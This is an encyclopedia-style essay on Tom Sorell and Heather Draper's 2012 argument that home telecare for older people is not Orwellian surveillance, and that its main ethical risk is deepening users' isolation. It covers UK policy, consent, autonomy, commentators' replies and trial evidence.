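# Tom Sorell and Heather Draper on Telecare, Surveillance and the Welfare State (2012)

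## What telecare is and why it was compared with Big Brother

Telecare uses alarms, sensors and electronic tags to remotely monitor vulnerable people who live in their own homes. Most of its users in the United Kingdom are older, and many get it through a local council. In *Telecare, surveillance, and the welfare state*, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper (2012) asked whether telecare is an objectionable extension of a "surveillance state". They argued that it is not Orwellian, and that the main objection to it is that it may deepen its users' isolation, rather than that it is intrusive. They thought isolation might be harder to put right than a loss of privacy.

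Sorell is a philosopher and Draper a medical ethicist. When they published *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* in 2014, Sorell was at the University of Warwick and Draper at the University of Birmingham, and both belonged to ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a robot as a home companion for older people. Their 2012 article is about much simpler equipment.

### From the pendant to the monitoring hub

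For example, an older woman who lives alone might wear a pendant with a button and have two sensors, one that detects falls and one on her front door. All three devices are ordinary.

One evening she slips in the kitchen. If she can reach the pendant, she presses it, and a unit connected to her telephone line phones the monitoring hub, a staffed call centre outside the home. British officials call this an alarm receiving centre. A call handler answers, tries to find out what has happened, and arranges any response that seems necessary, such as a few words of reassurance, a call to a neighbour with a key, or an ambulance. If the fall has knocked her out, the fall sensor has to raise the alert.

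The door sensor can register that the door has opened at an odd hour or stayed open for an abnormally long time. Neither event is necessarily an emergency. A resident who opens the door at three in the morning may have wandered off in confusion or may be letting the cat in, and whoever is monitoring the sensor has to decide which is more likely. Other common sensors record how long a person spends in bed or in the bathroom, and there too a departure from the usual pattern prompts someone outside to check.

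Jennifer Lynch's doctoral thesis, *Policy Aspirations and Practice in English Telecare* (2015), which Sorell co-supervised, describes a common division of telecare equipment into three generations. The earliest devices are alarms that the user sets off. Later ones monitor continuously and trigger an alarm by themselves, and the most recent use broadband to put the user in touch with family or professionals, partly in the hope of reducing loneliness. British services use all three at once. The difference between the first two matters for surveillance because a pendant alarm transmits nothing until the user presses it, whereas sensors can send out information about her when she has not called for help and may not want any.

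Sorell and Draper distinguish telecare, which monitors how a person is using the house, from telehealth, which remotely monitors a medical condition that has put someone in hospital or could do so. If the same woman had heart disease and a machine sent her blood pressure to a nurse each morning, that would be telehealth.

The Audit Commission's *Implementing telecare* (2004), a guide for English public bodies, counted "physiological" monitoring as part of telecare, and Lynch notes that it used telecare, telehealth and telemedicine interchangeably. British writers who do separate the terms tend to follow the administrative division between the National Health Service, which is responsible for medical care, and local councils, which are responsible for social care. Americans mostly think of telecare as telemedicine, and their government is not typically responsible for it. Sorell and Draper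 concluded that a link between telecare and a surveillance state is even harder to establish in the United States than in Europe.

### Why the British state promoted it

The state was interested in telecare mainly because the population was ageing, institutional care was expensive, and most older people do not want to live in institutions. Lynch cites a forecast that people aged 85 and over would make up 5% of the British population by 2034, while smaller families would leave fewer relatives to care for them. The roughly 15 million people with long-term conditions already accounted for 70% of health spending. A woman who can manage at home with a pendant and some sensors may put off a hospital stay or a move to a care home, which the public would often have to pay for.

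A royal commission on long-term care recognised the potential of telecare as early as 1999. Five years later the Audit Commission presented technology as a way out of a spiral that led to "dependency, wasted lives and higher public expenditure", a phrase that combines the interests of older people with those of the Treasury. From April 2006 the government gave councils £80 million over two years. According to the social-work magazine Community Care, this was supposed to help another 160,000 older people live safely at home, which works out at £500 each. The magazine also reported that 90% of older people wanted to stay in their own homes. The Department of Health aimed to make telecare available in every home that needed it by December 2010.

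The government also paid for a large randomised trial, the Whole System Demonstrator, with more than 6,000 participants at three sites. The first results, reported in 2011, were about telehealth and were encouraging, with fewer deaths and emergency admissions. Ministers and the industry then agreed to bring the technology to 3 million people by 2017, but the campaign missed its first target and NHS England took it over within about a year. The trial's findings on telecare, which appeared after Sorell and Draper's article, were much weaker. According to Lynch, telecare was not a cost-effective alternative to usual care and did not reduce people's use of other services, although the researchers said savings might take longer to appear.

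This casts doubt on Sorell and Draper's premise that telecare reduces the cost of public care. Their concern about isolation would still apply if telecare saved nothing, because it depends only on public bodies adopting telecare in the hope of saving money, which they have done.

Fothergill, Hayes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence*, a review of 32 studies, that English councils still offer telecare to prevent or delay the need for care, despite mixed evidence that it does so. They put the number of users in the UK at 1.7 million. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025) puts it at 2 million and adds that one large supplier alone handles 4 million calls a year. Both figures are uncertain. Lynch gives 1.7 million for the years around 2010, so either the number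 of users has hardly changed or an old estimate is still being used, and the department acknowledges that data on the market are limited.

The department's plan deals with a more basic problem than privacy, which is that an alarm's signal may not reach the hub at all. Telephone companies are replacing Britain's analogue landlines with digital ones and are due to finish by the end of January 2027. Older alarms fail more often on the new lines, and some users have died after their devices did not work properly following the switch. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Digital telecare commissioning guidelines* (2026), which gives councils guidance on the resilience of personal alarms as well as data protection. A month later Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026) reported that about a million lines had yet to switch.

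### Where the comparison with Big Brother came from

Big Brother is the figurehead of the state in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the authorities watch citizens in their homes through two-way screens. Sorell and Draper point to two facts, besides ordinary privacy concerns, that help explain why people apply the name to telecare. Some British users have said they feel uneasy about a "Big Brother" monitoring them, and terrorist suspects under house arrest have worn the same kind of electronic tag that alerts a telecare hub when someone with dementia wanders.

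Users make this complaint in a number of studies, and it covers several different worries. Lynch describes a trial of videophones in several European countries in which older people felt self-conscious about their appearance and feared that others could see into their homes. Someone suggested blocking the device with a physical screen when it was not in use. In another study, older people discussing a health technology still being designed expected it to track all sorts of activities, which the researchers put down to a misunderstanding of what it could do. Participants elsewhere spoke of surveillance gradually increasing in the name of safety, or wanted to know who would find out that their health was getting worse, a question about daughters, doctors and social workers more than the police. A person can dislike all of these things without believing that the state is spying on her, which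 is one reason not to read too much into the words "Big Brother".

Professionals used the phrase too. One writer in Community Care credited the government with taking the "big brother" potential of telecare seriously in its background papers, but complained that nobody had systematically consulted service users before the £80 million was committed. *Monitoring people with dementia*, an article about a system of small movement sensors, remarks on how readily monitoring attracts words such as "surveillance" and "intrusive". The system had no cameras and recorded a person's movements between rooms as a line on a 24-hour chart.

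The comparison with terrorist suspects is about hardware. In a typical tracking system for people with dementia, as Community Care describes it, the person carries a device that sends its location to a central computer, which can alert a carer or relative if the person leaves a set area. Some systems also let relatives look up the location whenever they want reassurance. Opponents have said that this tracking may breach human rights. A tag on a suspect similarly alerts somebody when the wearer goes where they should not. The resemblance is real and understandably disturbs people, but the two uses can differ in who sets the boundary, for whose sake, and what happens after an alert. Sorell and Draper's defence of telecare rests on those differences.

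The unease continued after the policy debates of the 2000s. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (2026), a review of 70 qualitative studies, found concerns about control and surveillance in 19 of them and about the confidentiality of personal data in 24. The review covers more technology than telecare, so these counts are weak evidence about pendants or door sensors in particular.

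### Autonomy and independence

Promoters of telecare usually say that it keeps people independent. Sorell and Draper also value independence, but they put autonomy first in their ethics of care technology. In their 2014 paper, they describe autonomy as choosing for oneself and acting on those choices. Independence is the ability to act on them without relying on other people's consent, co-operation or resources.

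Sorell and Draper give the example of a man who decides to spend his life at sea. The decision is entirely his own, but he can carry it out only if a shipping company hires him. His choice of occupation is autonomous, but he is not an independent sailor. To be one, he would need a suitable boat of his own for as long as he wanted to keep sailing.

The woman with the pendant is in a similar position. She may have decided to stay in her house against the advice of her whole family. That decision is hers with or without telecare, but her ability to carry it out depends on her strength, her money and the help she can get. Telecare provides some of that help, but it also makes her reliant on a call handler, a working telephone line and whoever holds the spare key. Sorell and Draper accept that in old age autonomy can coexist more or less constantly with this kind of dependence.

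They also identify a narrower use of "independence", common in discussions of older people, where it means keeping oneself clean, fed, sheltered and unharmed without constant assistance. Policy can narrow the word further. At the English council where Lynch did her fieldwork, promoting people's independence very often came to mean reducing their dependence on the state, and some people with learning disabilities received equipment instead of hours of care. Most of those she interviewed could not recall being involved in the decision. They had become more independent as the council understood the word, but it is much less clear that they had gained any autonomy, and if they had wanted to keep the visits, they had probably lost some.

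### Telecare as a test for medical ethics

Sorell's *The Limits of Principlism and Recourse to Theory* (2011), published a year before the article with Draper, used telecare to examine principlism, a standard method in medical ethics. Developed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, principlism assesses medical decisions against four principles instead of a complete moral theory: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Sorell accepted using the principles on stock topics such as decisions at the end of life, but he worried that relying on a familiar list may cause a writer to miss something morally important in less mainstream subjects. He thought more theoretical work could partly make up for this, though he saw a use for both approaches.

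Isolation is plausibly the kind of problem people miss when they rely on the four principles. The surveillance charge fits the principles easily, as a conflict between a person's autonomy and the good that monitoring does her. But the woman in our example could agree to the equipment, benefit from it, and still see fewer people than before. A defender of the four principles would fairly reply that loneliness is a harm, and so falls under nonmaleficence. Sorell's claim is compatible with that reply, because he was warning about what people overlook when they work from a formula, not about what the formula could include.

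The 2012 article appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which prints a "target article" together with short commentaries by other scholars. Sorell and Draper's piece takes up nine pages of the September issue, and the commentaries follow directly. The listings on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, include three of them. Caroline Huang and Tanya Goldhaber wrote about telecare as an extension of modern communications technology, Luca Chiapperino and colleagues about what autonomy should mean in this setting, and Adrian Guta and colleagues about what the French philosopher Michel Foucault could add to the debate. None of the three is longer than three pages, which is enough to raise an objection but leaves little room to support it with evidence.

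## Is home monitoring objectionable surveillance?

Sorell and Draper gave a compact version of their defence in a note to their 2014 paper on care robots, which refers readers to the 2012 article for the full discussion. In the note, they ask whether the "Big Brother" aspects that some users dislike count against telecare morally. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The "Big Brother" aspects of telecare count against it only if its purpose is similar enough to that of state security surveillance.
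2. State security surveillance looks for evidence of behaviour that is illegal or endangers the state. It serves the public or the state, not the person watched.
3. Telecare serves the person monitored.
4. In Western countries, telecare enters people's homes only with their consent.
5. When telecare detects trouble, the result is rescue or medical help for someone already known to need it, and not arrest, prosecution or prison.

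All five premises come from the 2014 note. Sorell and Draper also mention a second test there, whether the sensors are necessary for their purpose, but they argue only about the purpose.

This is a good reply to the comparison with tagged terrorist suspects. It holds even though the GPS trackers some people with dementia carry derive from equipment for tracking offenders, as Eccles (2015) points out in *Telecare technologies and isolation*.

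However, the argument compares telecare with only one kind of objectionable surveillance, that of Big Brother. A mother who secretly reads her grown-up daughter's letters for the daughter's own good is not Big Brother, but the daughter has every right to object. Telecare differs from this case mainly because the person monitored has agreed to it, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

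The third premise is true only with qualifications. In a companion article, *Telecare, remote monitoring and care*, Draper and Sorell say that automated monitoring may reduce the demands on carers' time and energy, and Eccles mentions the peace of mind it gives relatives. A service that lets a daughter sleep at night can still be mainly for her mother. Monitoring for assessment is a harder case. *Monitoring people with dementia* describes how staff in British councils and mental health trusts used movement sensors to assess people with dementia who lived alone. This was the system's intended use, not function creep, but public bodies were still collecting evidence about people in their homes. Those people did not face arrest, but they might fear that an assessment would affect whether they could go on living there, and the contrast between rescue and arrest leaves out that fear.

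### People who cannot consent or have little choice

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to agree to a tag, or to remember having agreed. The fourth premise then fails for some of the people whose tags prompted the comparison with suspects. Sorell and Draper's 2014 discussion of consent is about older people who are frail but can make their own decisions. The defence of monitoring people who lack that ability has to rest on benefit and rescue.

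Suppose a man with dementia leaves his street and his tag alerts the hub, which phones his son, who brings him back. The tag sends the same signal whether the man was lost beside a main road or on his way to a shop he has used for forty years. Bringing him back is a rescue in the first case but closer to confinement in the second.

There is a case for tracking people with dementia. Eccles reports evidence that GPS devices let them keep going out, which is good for their health and gives them more chances to meet others. A device gives more freedom to someone whose family would otherwise lock the door. But other people have to keep it charged and be ready to fetch the wearer. Eccles also mentions "curious wearers" who pull out the leads. Some may be curious, but a person who can no longer refuse in words might be refusing this way, and whoever manages the device should consider that.

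Under Alzheimer Europe's (2010) guidelines, assistive technology should first of all benefit the person with dementia. Relatives may have other priorities. For *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, Berridge (2018) interviewed American officials. One said families had asked for cameras to watch a relative with dementia while they were at work. Another asked whether GPS tracking might be great for the family but bad for a person who gets anxious. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* describes workshops in which people involved in caring for people with dementia discussed a camera service that would give families access to the pictures. They supported the idea but had significant reservations about privacy. The workshops are useful evidence of carers' views, but carers' support cannot replace the consent of the people on camera.

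The defence can still hold in this case if someone outside the family checks, more than once, that the tag benefits the wearer and that nothing less restrictive would work. Sorell and Draper's five premises do not include such a safeguard.

Other people can consent but have poor options. Eccles reports cases where telecare was the only help available to people at home and the alternative was an institution. Some clients also resisted when monitoring equipment replaced care workers who used to check on them. In *Ageing with telecare: care or coercion in austerity?*, Mort, Roberts and Callen (2013) connected the promotion of telecare with shrinking care budgets.

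Consent can still count when every option is bad, as when a patient agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die. But the surgeon did not choose her illness, whereas a council does choose, within its budget, what help to offer. A woman's consent to sensors looks sound if the council could offer her nothing before, because she has gained an option. Her consent means much less if the council stopped her daily visits and then offered sensors in their place. Berridge argues that monitoring is not ethically sound merely because it is less bad than a nursing home, and that people must know they can withdraw their consent. Someone who would have to leave her home if she switched off the sensors cannot withdraw her consent in any useful sense.

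She may still be right to choose telecare, even to protect her privacy. Eccles notes that institutional care compromises privacy significantly, and *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* describes cameras as a widely recognised technology in Nordic elder care. Her complaint would be that the council left her so few options, which is serious but has little to do with Orwellian surveillance.

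### Public money for monitoring in the United States

Sorell and Draper thought the surveillance charge was even weaker in the United States, partly because the government there was not typically responsible for telecare. By 2018 that reason was out of date for some poorer Americans. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had become the first large third-party payer to cover passive monitoring of older people at home. Berridge interviewed 43 people, most of them from state Medicaid programmes or the managed care organisations that contract with them, about policy in 15 states. Ten states covered location tracking, nine covered activity sensors and five covered cameras, including some baby monitors. All three are telecare in the British sense, not telemedicine.

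A government that pays for monitoring through Medicaid without knowing whom it is monitoring may be negligent, but it is hardly spying on them. Only three of the 15 states had records that would let them count the users of any of these technologies, and none of the officials produced the figures when Berridge asked for them. Where managed care organisations provided the services, the states did not know what equipment those organisations were supplying.

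The interviews cast more doubt on the premise about consent. Minnesota had a committee to review requests for cameras and was working on forms to explain people's rights. Elsewhere, Berridge found no process for ensuring informed consent or for discussing what monitoring would involve, and a third of the interviewees said their offices had never considered the ethical issues. Individual care coordinators may well have asked permission anyway. Berridge interviewed officials, not the people they served, so the study cannot show how many Americans had monitoring they did not want. But Sorell and Draper's premise is that telecare is installed in Western homes *only* with consent, and most of these states had no way of knowing whether that was true.

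### The commentators' objections

Huang and Goldhaber's commentary, which PhilArchive lists as *Malicious Meddling or Transparent Tracking?*, relates telecare to modern communications technology. Any comparison of telecare with a mobile phone has to allow for a difference in control, since most people choose their own phones and can leave them in a drawer.

In *What autonomy for telecare?*, Chiapperino, Annoni and colleagues (2012) attack the first premise, focusing mainly on control. They argue that the contrast with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* holds only if the one disturbing feature of Orwell's technology is that a policing authority controls it. In their view, the user studies that Sorell and Draper themselves cite point to a different cause of distress, users' lack of control over the equipment.

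Sorell and Draper read the evidence in a similar way. In 2014 they wrote that surveys had found users disliked losing control over whether other people learned of their increasing frailty. A user could make that complaint whether the person who found out was a kind nurse or a policeman. If the complaint is fair, the first premise sets the wrong test, and the monitoring could be objectionable even if the other four premises are true.

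Chiapperino and colleagues also think the article relies on too thin an idea of autonomy. They quote Sorell and Draper as describing autonomy as a capacity to make and carry out short- and long-term plans, and call this account "internalist" because it locates autonomy in the person. They propose an "externalist" account, on which autonomy also requires control over one's situation and the absence of severe constraints. When a call handler decides whether to phone her daughter, the woman with the pendant loses some of her autonomy on the externalist account, though she can still be fully autonomous on the internalist one.

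The dispute is partly about words, because Sorell and Draper count much of what the externalist wants as "independence" rather than autonomy. The dispute still matters because they give autonomy priority, so whatever falls outside autonomy gets less protection. But the externalist account may support telecare more than its proponents expect. Frail people often have little control over their circumstances, with or without sensors. A woman who lies on the kitchen floor all night because nobody knows she has fallen is severely constrained, and a fall sensor can end that constraint, even if it reports to an outsider.

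Two other commentaries concern how monitoring may affect the person being monitored. Nagel and Remmers, whom Eccles quotes, argued that immersion in technology might alter self-determination by "changing how users of technology perceive themselves". An example elsewhere in Eccles's article suggests how this could happen. People who wear fall detectors may take fewer risks because they don't want to set off the detectors and appear vulnerable. They then move about less and may lose some strength and stamina.

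This is awkward for the fourth premise because people consent before the change happens. A woman may be confident on the stairs when she accepts a fall detector in March. If by December she thinks of herself as someone who falls, she may accept the next device more readily. Asking her again would help, although her answer would now reflect her greater caution. That seems a reason to review consent regularly rather than to reject telecare. Walking sticks can also change how people see themselves, and Eccles presents the effect of fall detectors as a risk without estimating how common it is.

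The other commentary, *Using Foucault to Recast the Telecare Debate*, by Guta, Gagnon and Jacob, cites two of Michel Foucault's lecture courses, *Security, Territory, Population* and *The Hermeneutics of the Subject*. Foucault is better known for his use of the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether the supervisor in the central tower was watching them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, Bentham expected inmates to assume that the supervisor was always watching, and to discipline themselves.

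Laviolette and Hanson (2008) had already made this comparison in *Home is Where the Heart Stopped*. They described the telecare system in Barnsley, in northern England, as a contemporary form of panopticism, though they said they were working through associations more than formal argument. The comparison gets round the fifth premise, because people can discipline themselves without fearing arrest. It fits the cautious wearer of the fall detector quite well, but not the user of a pendant alarm, who sets it off herself.

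### Sending the alert to the resident

In 2014 Sorell and Draper took a position that meets part of the control objection. They wrote that older people who can make their own decisions should probably have technology they control themselves rather than technology controlled by outsiders, because it respects their autonomy better. A smoke or bath sensor can warn the resident instead of the hub, and she can press her alarm if she cannot cope. A medication sensor can tell her that she has missed her tablets and leave the decision to her. Such equipment monitors hazards in the house rather than the resident. Sorell and Draper would also let the resident decide what counts as an emergency, so she could choose not to treat a fall as one if she thinks she can manage.

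When the woman who slips in her kitchen has a fall sensor that alerts the hub, a call handler asks whether she is hurt. She isn't, and would like to get up in her own time, but the handler now knows she has fallen, and she no longer has full say over whether anyone comes to the house. If the sensor alerts only her, she can decide whether to press the pendant and whether to tell her daughter. She then has the control that Chiapperino and colleagues say users lack, at least over this fall.

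The alert is no use to her if she is unconscious. One compromise is a device that warns her first and the hub a minute later, unless she cancels the alert. But someone has to set the delay and decide whether the hub can see cancelled alerts, and if she doesn't make those decisions, her control is fairly limited. She might also cancel an alert after breaking her wrist because she is afraid of ending up in a care home. Sorell and Draper accept such risks because they hold that older people without cognitive impairment have the same right as other adults to make their own mistakes and take the consequences.

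User control also makes Sorell and Draper's second test, which they neglect, harder to pass. If a resident can usually call for help herself, a council needs a better reason for sending the hub a continuous record of when she gets out of bed.

It does much less for the people discussed earlier. A man with severe dementia may not understand a warning. A woman who controls her own alarm still cannot control whether the council will pay for a carer to visit, which on an externalist view also affects her autonomy.

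### Feeling watched and losing control

Xianghui Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, studied both complaints, the loss of control and the sense of being watched. Huang began by interviewing 15 older people in Hangzhou, China, who had used or encountered "smart" care services. They valued the alerts and health monitoring, but became uneasy when a system moved from displaying information to making judgments. One phrase from the interviews was "it feels like there are always eyes in the house".

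Huang then ran an experiment with 255 people aged 60 or over, of whom 233 gave usable answers. Each read one of two randomly assigned descriptions. In one, a system continuously collected data on people's activities and health, issued warnings and suggestions, and shaped the care that followed. In the other, the system mainly recorded and displayed information, and older people and community staff worked out the care together. Participants rated how they would feel on scales from 1 to 7.

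| Average rating | Less algorithmic system | More algorithmic system | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling watched | 3.95 | 4.27 | 0.34 |
| Feeling that the system takes over decisions | 4.13 | 4.43 | 0.35 |
| Feeling autonomous | 4.06 | 3.66 | −0.42 |

The differences are modest, but they support Chiapperino and colleagues. Both descriptions were of community care with no policing purpose, yet people felt more watched and less autonomous under the more algorithmic system. Feeling watched was almost unrelated to feeling that the system took over decisions (a correlation of 0.05), so it seems to be distinct from a sense of losing control. But the descriptions differed both in how much the system monitored and in who made the decisions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

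Huang also surveyed people in Hangzhou and Ningbo who had used or encountered such services, and analysed 298 responses. Those who thought algorithms were more heavily involved in their care felt more watched, less autonomous, and more strongly that the system was taking over decisions. In this group, feeling watched and feeling that the system was taking over did correlate somewhat (0.29). The survey is weaker evidence about cause because it was taken at a single point in time, and it provides little evidence about particular devices because it asked for an overall impression of whatever services people had used.

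Huang's most interesting result concerns digital literacy. Heavier algorithmic involvement was linked to a feeling of losing control over decisions, but this link was less than half as strong for people who were good at using and understanding digital technology as for people who were worse at it. Digital literacy made no statistically significant difference to the feeling of being watched. Teaching people how their equipment works may therefore help them feel more in control of decisions but do little about feeling watched. Sending alerts to the resident might do more, but Huang did not compare devices that report to the user with devices that report to somebody else.

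## Isolation as the main objection to telecare

A woman could agree to her sensors, control every alert and know exactly where her data go, and still speak to nobody from one weekend to the next. Sorell and Draper's case for treating this as the main objection to telecare has five steps:

1. Public bodies adopt telecare partly to reduce what they spend on health and social care.
2. Some of the saving comes from fewer visits by paid carers.
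3. For some users, those visits are much of their contact with other people.
4. Telecare that helps these users live independently can therefore deepen their isolation.
5. A state that adopts telecare to save money must address isolation as well as promote independence.

The first, fourth and fifth steps come from Sorell and Draper's 2012 article. The second draws on their 2014 paper, where they say that assistive technology sometimes reduces visits from care assistants and other carers. The third has to be true for the argument to work, since losing a visit isolates only people who have few other visitors.

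The first three steps are empirical, and the fourth follows from them. The fifth also needs a moral premise, perhaps that a public body owes something to the people who lose out when it saves money. A council might answer that it sends carers to wash and dress people and never promised them conversation. But if it knows that the carer is the only person a woman talks to all day, it knows that replacing the visits with telecare takes away her only daily conversation.

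Councils can also use telecare to save money without cutting visits, by keeping people out of care homes. A woman who stays in her own house for three more years spends that time without other residents and staff around her. She may much prefer living at home, but telecare can prolong her isolation even if the council doesn't cut her visits.

Privacy problems are easier to fix than isolation. A council can remove a sensor or change who receives its alerts, often at little cost, but reducing isolation takes other people's time, which the council hoped to save. Giving the user control may not reduce her isolation, because an older person who manages her own life often does so because she is alone, as Sorell and Draper point out. They were still cautious about how far telecare is to blame, writing in 2014 that it is "not always easy to determine" whether telecare must increase isolation to achieve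 its aims.

### Savings and visits in the Whole System Demonstrator trial

The telecare part of England's Whole System Demonstrator trial is the best test of whether the savings exist. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) compared telecare with usual care over 12 months. The trial recruited 2,600 people with social care needs through 217 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham, and randomised practices instead of individual patients. The researchers analysed records for 2,426 of those recruited. People in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant and about four other devices on average, such as bed sensors and smoke detectors. Usual care could also include a pendant alarm, so the trial mainly tested what the newer equipment added.

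| Over 12 months | Usual care | Telecare |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 49.2% | 46.8% |
| Moved permanently into a care home | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Weeks of home care per person | 15.36 | 15.41 |
| Cost of social care per person | £4,287 | £4,210 |
| Cost of hospital care per person | £2,604 | £2,846 |

Any of these differences could be due to chance. The difference in hospital admissions became statistically significant after one kind of adjustment for the patients' characteristics, but not after another. The cost figures also leave out the cost of the telecare itself.

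The results weaken both the savings premise and the second step of the isolation argument. If people with telecare kept receiving home care for as many weeks as people without it, there is no sign that they lost their visitors.

This is only mildly reassuring, because Steventon and colleagues counted weeks of home care, not hours or visits. If a woman's carer used to come twice a day and now comes once, their measure would show no change. Only about a third of the participants had received any council-funded social care in the three months before the trial, so most had no such visits to lose when it began. Henderson, Knapp and colleagues (2014) explain in *Cost-effectiveness of telecare for people with social care needs* that the trial tested telecare in addition to standard care. It therefore cannot show what happens when a council offers sensors instead of a carer.

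Some councils have done that, including the one in Lynch's thesis. In a later article based on an English case study, Lynch, Glasby and Robinson concluded that uncritical telecare policy can have unintended consequences that "deepen people's isolation" and reduce the benefits to the organisation.

A council may therefore be able to save money only by cutting the visits, at the expense of the people who most need company. If telecare is not cost-effective, the money might be better spent on making home care available to more people, according to an article in Pulse, a magazine for British doctors.

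### Monitoring and care

According to Eccles, the Audit Commission saw technology-based care as a potential "win/win", both better and cheaper. In their companion article, Draper and Sorell reject that description and argue that telecare aggravates long-standing ethical tensions in the care of older people.

Sorell and Draper suggest that remote and impersonal monitoring seems to fall short of care. Monitoring may show that a woman got up at 7:40 and that her front door has stayed shut, but a carer in her kitchen would notice that she is wearing yesterday's clothes and has not touched her lunch. Some services have replaced the morning visit with a phone call. Eccles warns that people may play down their difficulties in a short call, whereas a visitor might have noticed signs they did not mention.

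The visits are easy to romanticise, though. Eccles describes British home care as increasingly rushed and impersonal, and accepts that telecare may be more reliable and attentive than human care under those conditions. He also cites Oudshoorn's research on call centres for heart patients, where staff and patients often developed relationships at a distance.

Draper and Sorell point out that carers can also use the time monitoring saves them for other kinds of care. A daughter who used to ring every morning to check that her mother was up could ring to talk about the garden instead, or she could stop ringing. Eccles thinks relatives may feel less inclined to visit once they know an alarm is in place, although some may make better use of their visits, and he sees no easy way to predict which will happen.

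Monitoring also gives carers more information, and Draper and Sorell warn that this can lead to a form of function creep that undermines independence. Suppose a council fits a door sensor because a woman once left her door open all night. Her son, who can see the log, notices that somebody leaves the house at midnight every Friday. In 2014 Sorell and Draper, citing the companion article, discussed a similar case in which an older person likes a younger visitor but the family suspects the visitor is after money. The family may be right, but Sorell and Draper would still leave the choice of company to the older person. If the son uses the log to stop the visits, he gains a say in whom his mother sees through a sensor that was meant to keep her independent, and she becomes more isolated.

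### Isolation and loneliness

Isolation is a lack of contact with other people, while loneliness is the distress that can accompany it. Eccles notes that many isolated people would not call themselves lonely, and that some see advantages in being alone. Sorell and Draper likewise accept that someone who dislikes all the available company might intelligibly choose isolation. They value contact that people choose, with people they choose, since social connections can also "empower busybodies".

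The distinction matters because the argument is about isolation, but much of the harm comes from loneliness. A council can count the visits it has cut, but it would have to ask people how the cuts affected them, and two people who lost the same visit might give quite different answers. Eccles reports that researchers have linked loneliness with depression, cardiovascular illness and dementia, though he cautions that these are associations that still need explaining.

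Eccles argues that the ethical frameworks used for telecare overlook loneliness because they rely on the four principles of biomedical ethics, which the frameworks' creators probably adopted by default. He thinks the principles suit acute medicine well but are less useful in long-term care, and that loneliness varies too much between people to fit easily into rules. He would add an ethic of care, an approach that Carol Gilligan pioneered and that starts from people's dependence on one another. On this approach, replacing a home visit with a call centre changes a relationship, and that matters morally even if the person receiving care has consented and comes to no obvious harm.

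Eccles's criticism of principlism resembles Sorell's own doubts about it. Eccles wrote that the literature had not discussed the ethics of isolation in telecare, but Sorell and Draper had made isolation their main objection three years earlier. Eccles's criticism applies better to the frameworks that officials use than to the theory behind them because, as he acknowledges, later editions of Beauchamp and Childress's textbook include a chapter on the ethic of care.

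Eccles differs from Sorell and Draper mainly in what he would do about isolation. They start from a person's choice to live in her own home and ask how to make up for the isolation. He questions the emphasis on keeping people in their own homes, and points to German schemes in which younger and older people live together, giving the younger ones affordable housing and the older ones company. He admits that Germany has a long history of co-operative housing and that the idea may not transfer easily to Britain.

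### Using the alarm for company

Eccles describes how Mort and colleagues observed telecare users setting off door alarms, perhaps without deliberation, so that someone at the call centre would talk to them. Managers considered this "inappropriate" and discussed removing the alarms because the conversations took up staff time. Sorell and Draper mention anecdotal reports of lonely people using alarms in the same way, and say that some of them may have no other way to get human contact.

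This behaviour supports the third step of the isolation argument, because people with plenty of company have little reason to ring an emergency line for a chat. It does not show that telecare made the callers lonely, since they may have been lonely already, in which case the alarm was doing them some good.

Mort and colleagues argue that home monitoring could coerce older people unless services respect a range of responses to it, including "non-use and 'misuse'". A woman who needs the equipment to stay at home may also have to accept the council's view of what it is for. Housing LIN, a British housing network, draws on the same research to suggest that misuse can improve people's wellbeing and should perhaps be celebrated.

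A call handler who is busy chatting cannot answer someone who has fallen, which is a good reason to employ more handlers or open a separate line. Removing the alarm would leave a lonely person with less company and less protection.

### When telecare supports independence

A 2025 realist review by Fothergill and colleagues examined how, when and for whom telecare supports independence, instead of averaging its effects. They found that telecare tended to reassure people who already felt at risk of losing their independence and trusted that help would come quickly. People who had chosen telecare felt more in control, whereas pressure from relatives or social services reinforced a sense of being frail. Some would give up privacy for constant monitoring, while others wanted to decide when to call for help.

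Services often ignored these differences and supplied a standard package, which people then abandoned or adapted to their own priorities. If so, an average result like that of the Whole System Demonstrator may hide the fact that telecare helped some people a good deal and was useless to others.

Fothergill and colleagues cite five studies in connection with the fear that telecare would mean fewer face-to-face meetings. Fears are weaker evidence than a count of lost visits, but they show that philosophers are not the only people who raise the objection. The researchers also suggest that telecare could reduce loneliness among people with few contacts, if the staff are friendly and people feel free to call. They regard pressing the alarm for company as a legitimate use. But they add that social care services do not currently use telecare to provide social support, and that more research is needed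 on whether they could. Fothergill and colleagues left out studies of specific illnesses such as dementia, and they say that people from ethnic minorities are underrepresented in their review.

### Video visits and daily calls

Sorell and Draper's partial answer to isolation is "virtual visiting" by video, on equipment that the user controls. It is fairly cheap, and a daughter who lives 200 miles away can see her mother and the state of the house without travelling. Earphones may even make the conversation easier to hear than it would be in a noisy room. Video allows intrusion, but perhaps no more than home visits do. Sorell and Draper also suggest that people who have kept up friendships online since they were young may feel less lonely when they can no longer get out. They accept that visits in person might do the most good, though these take more time and money.

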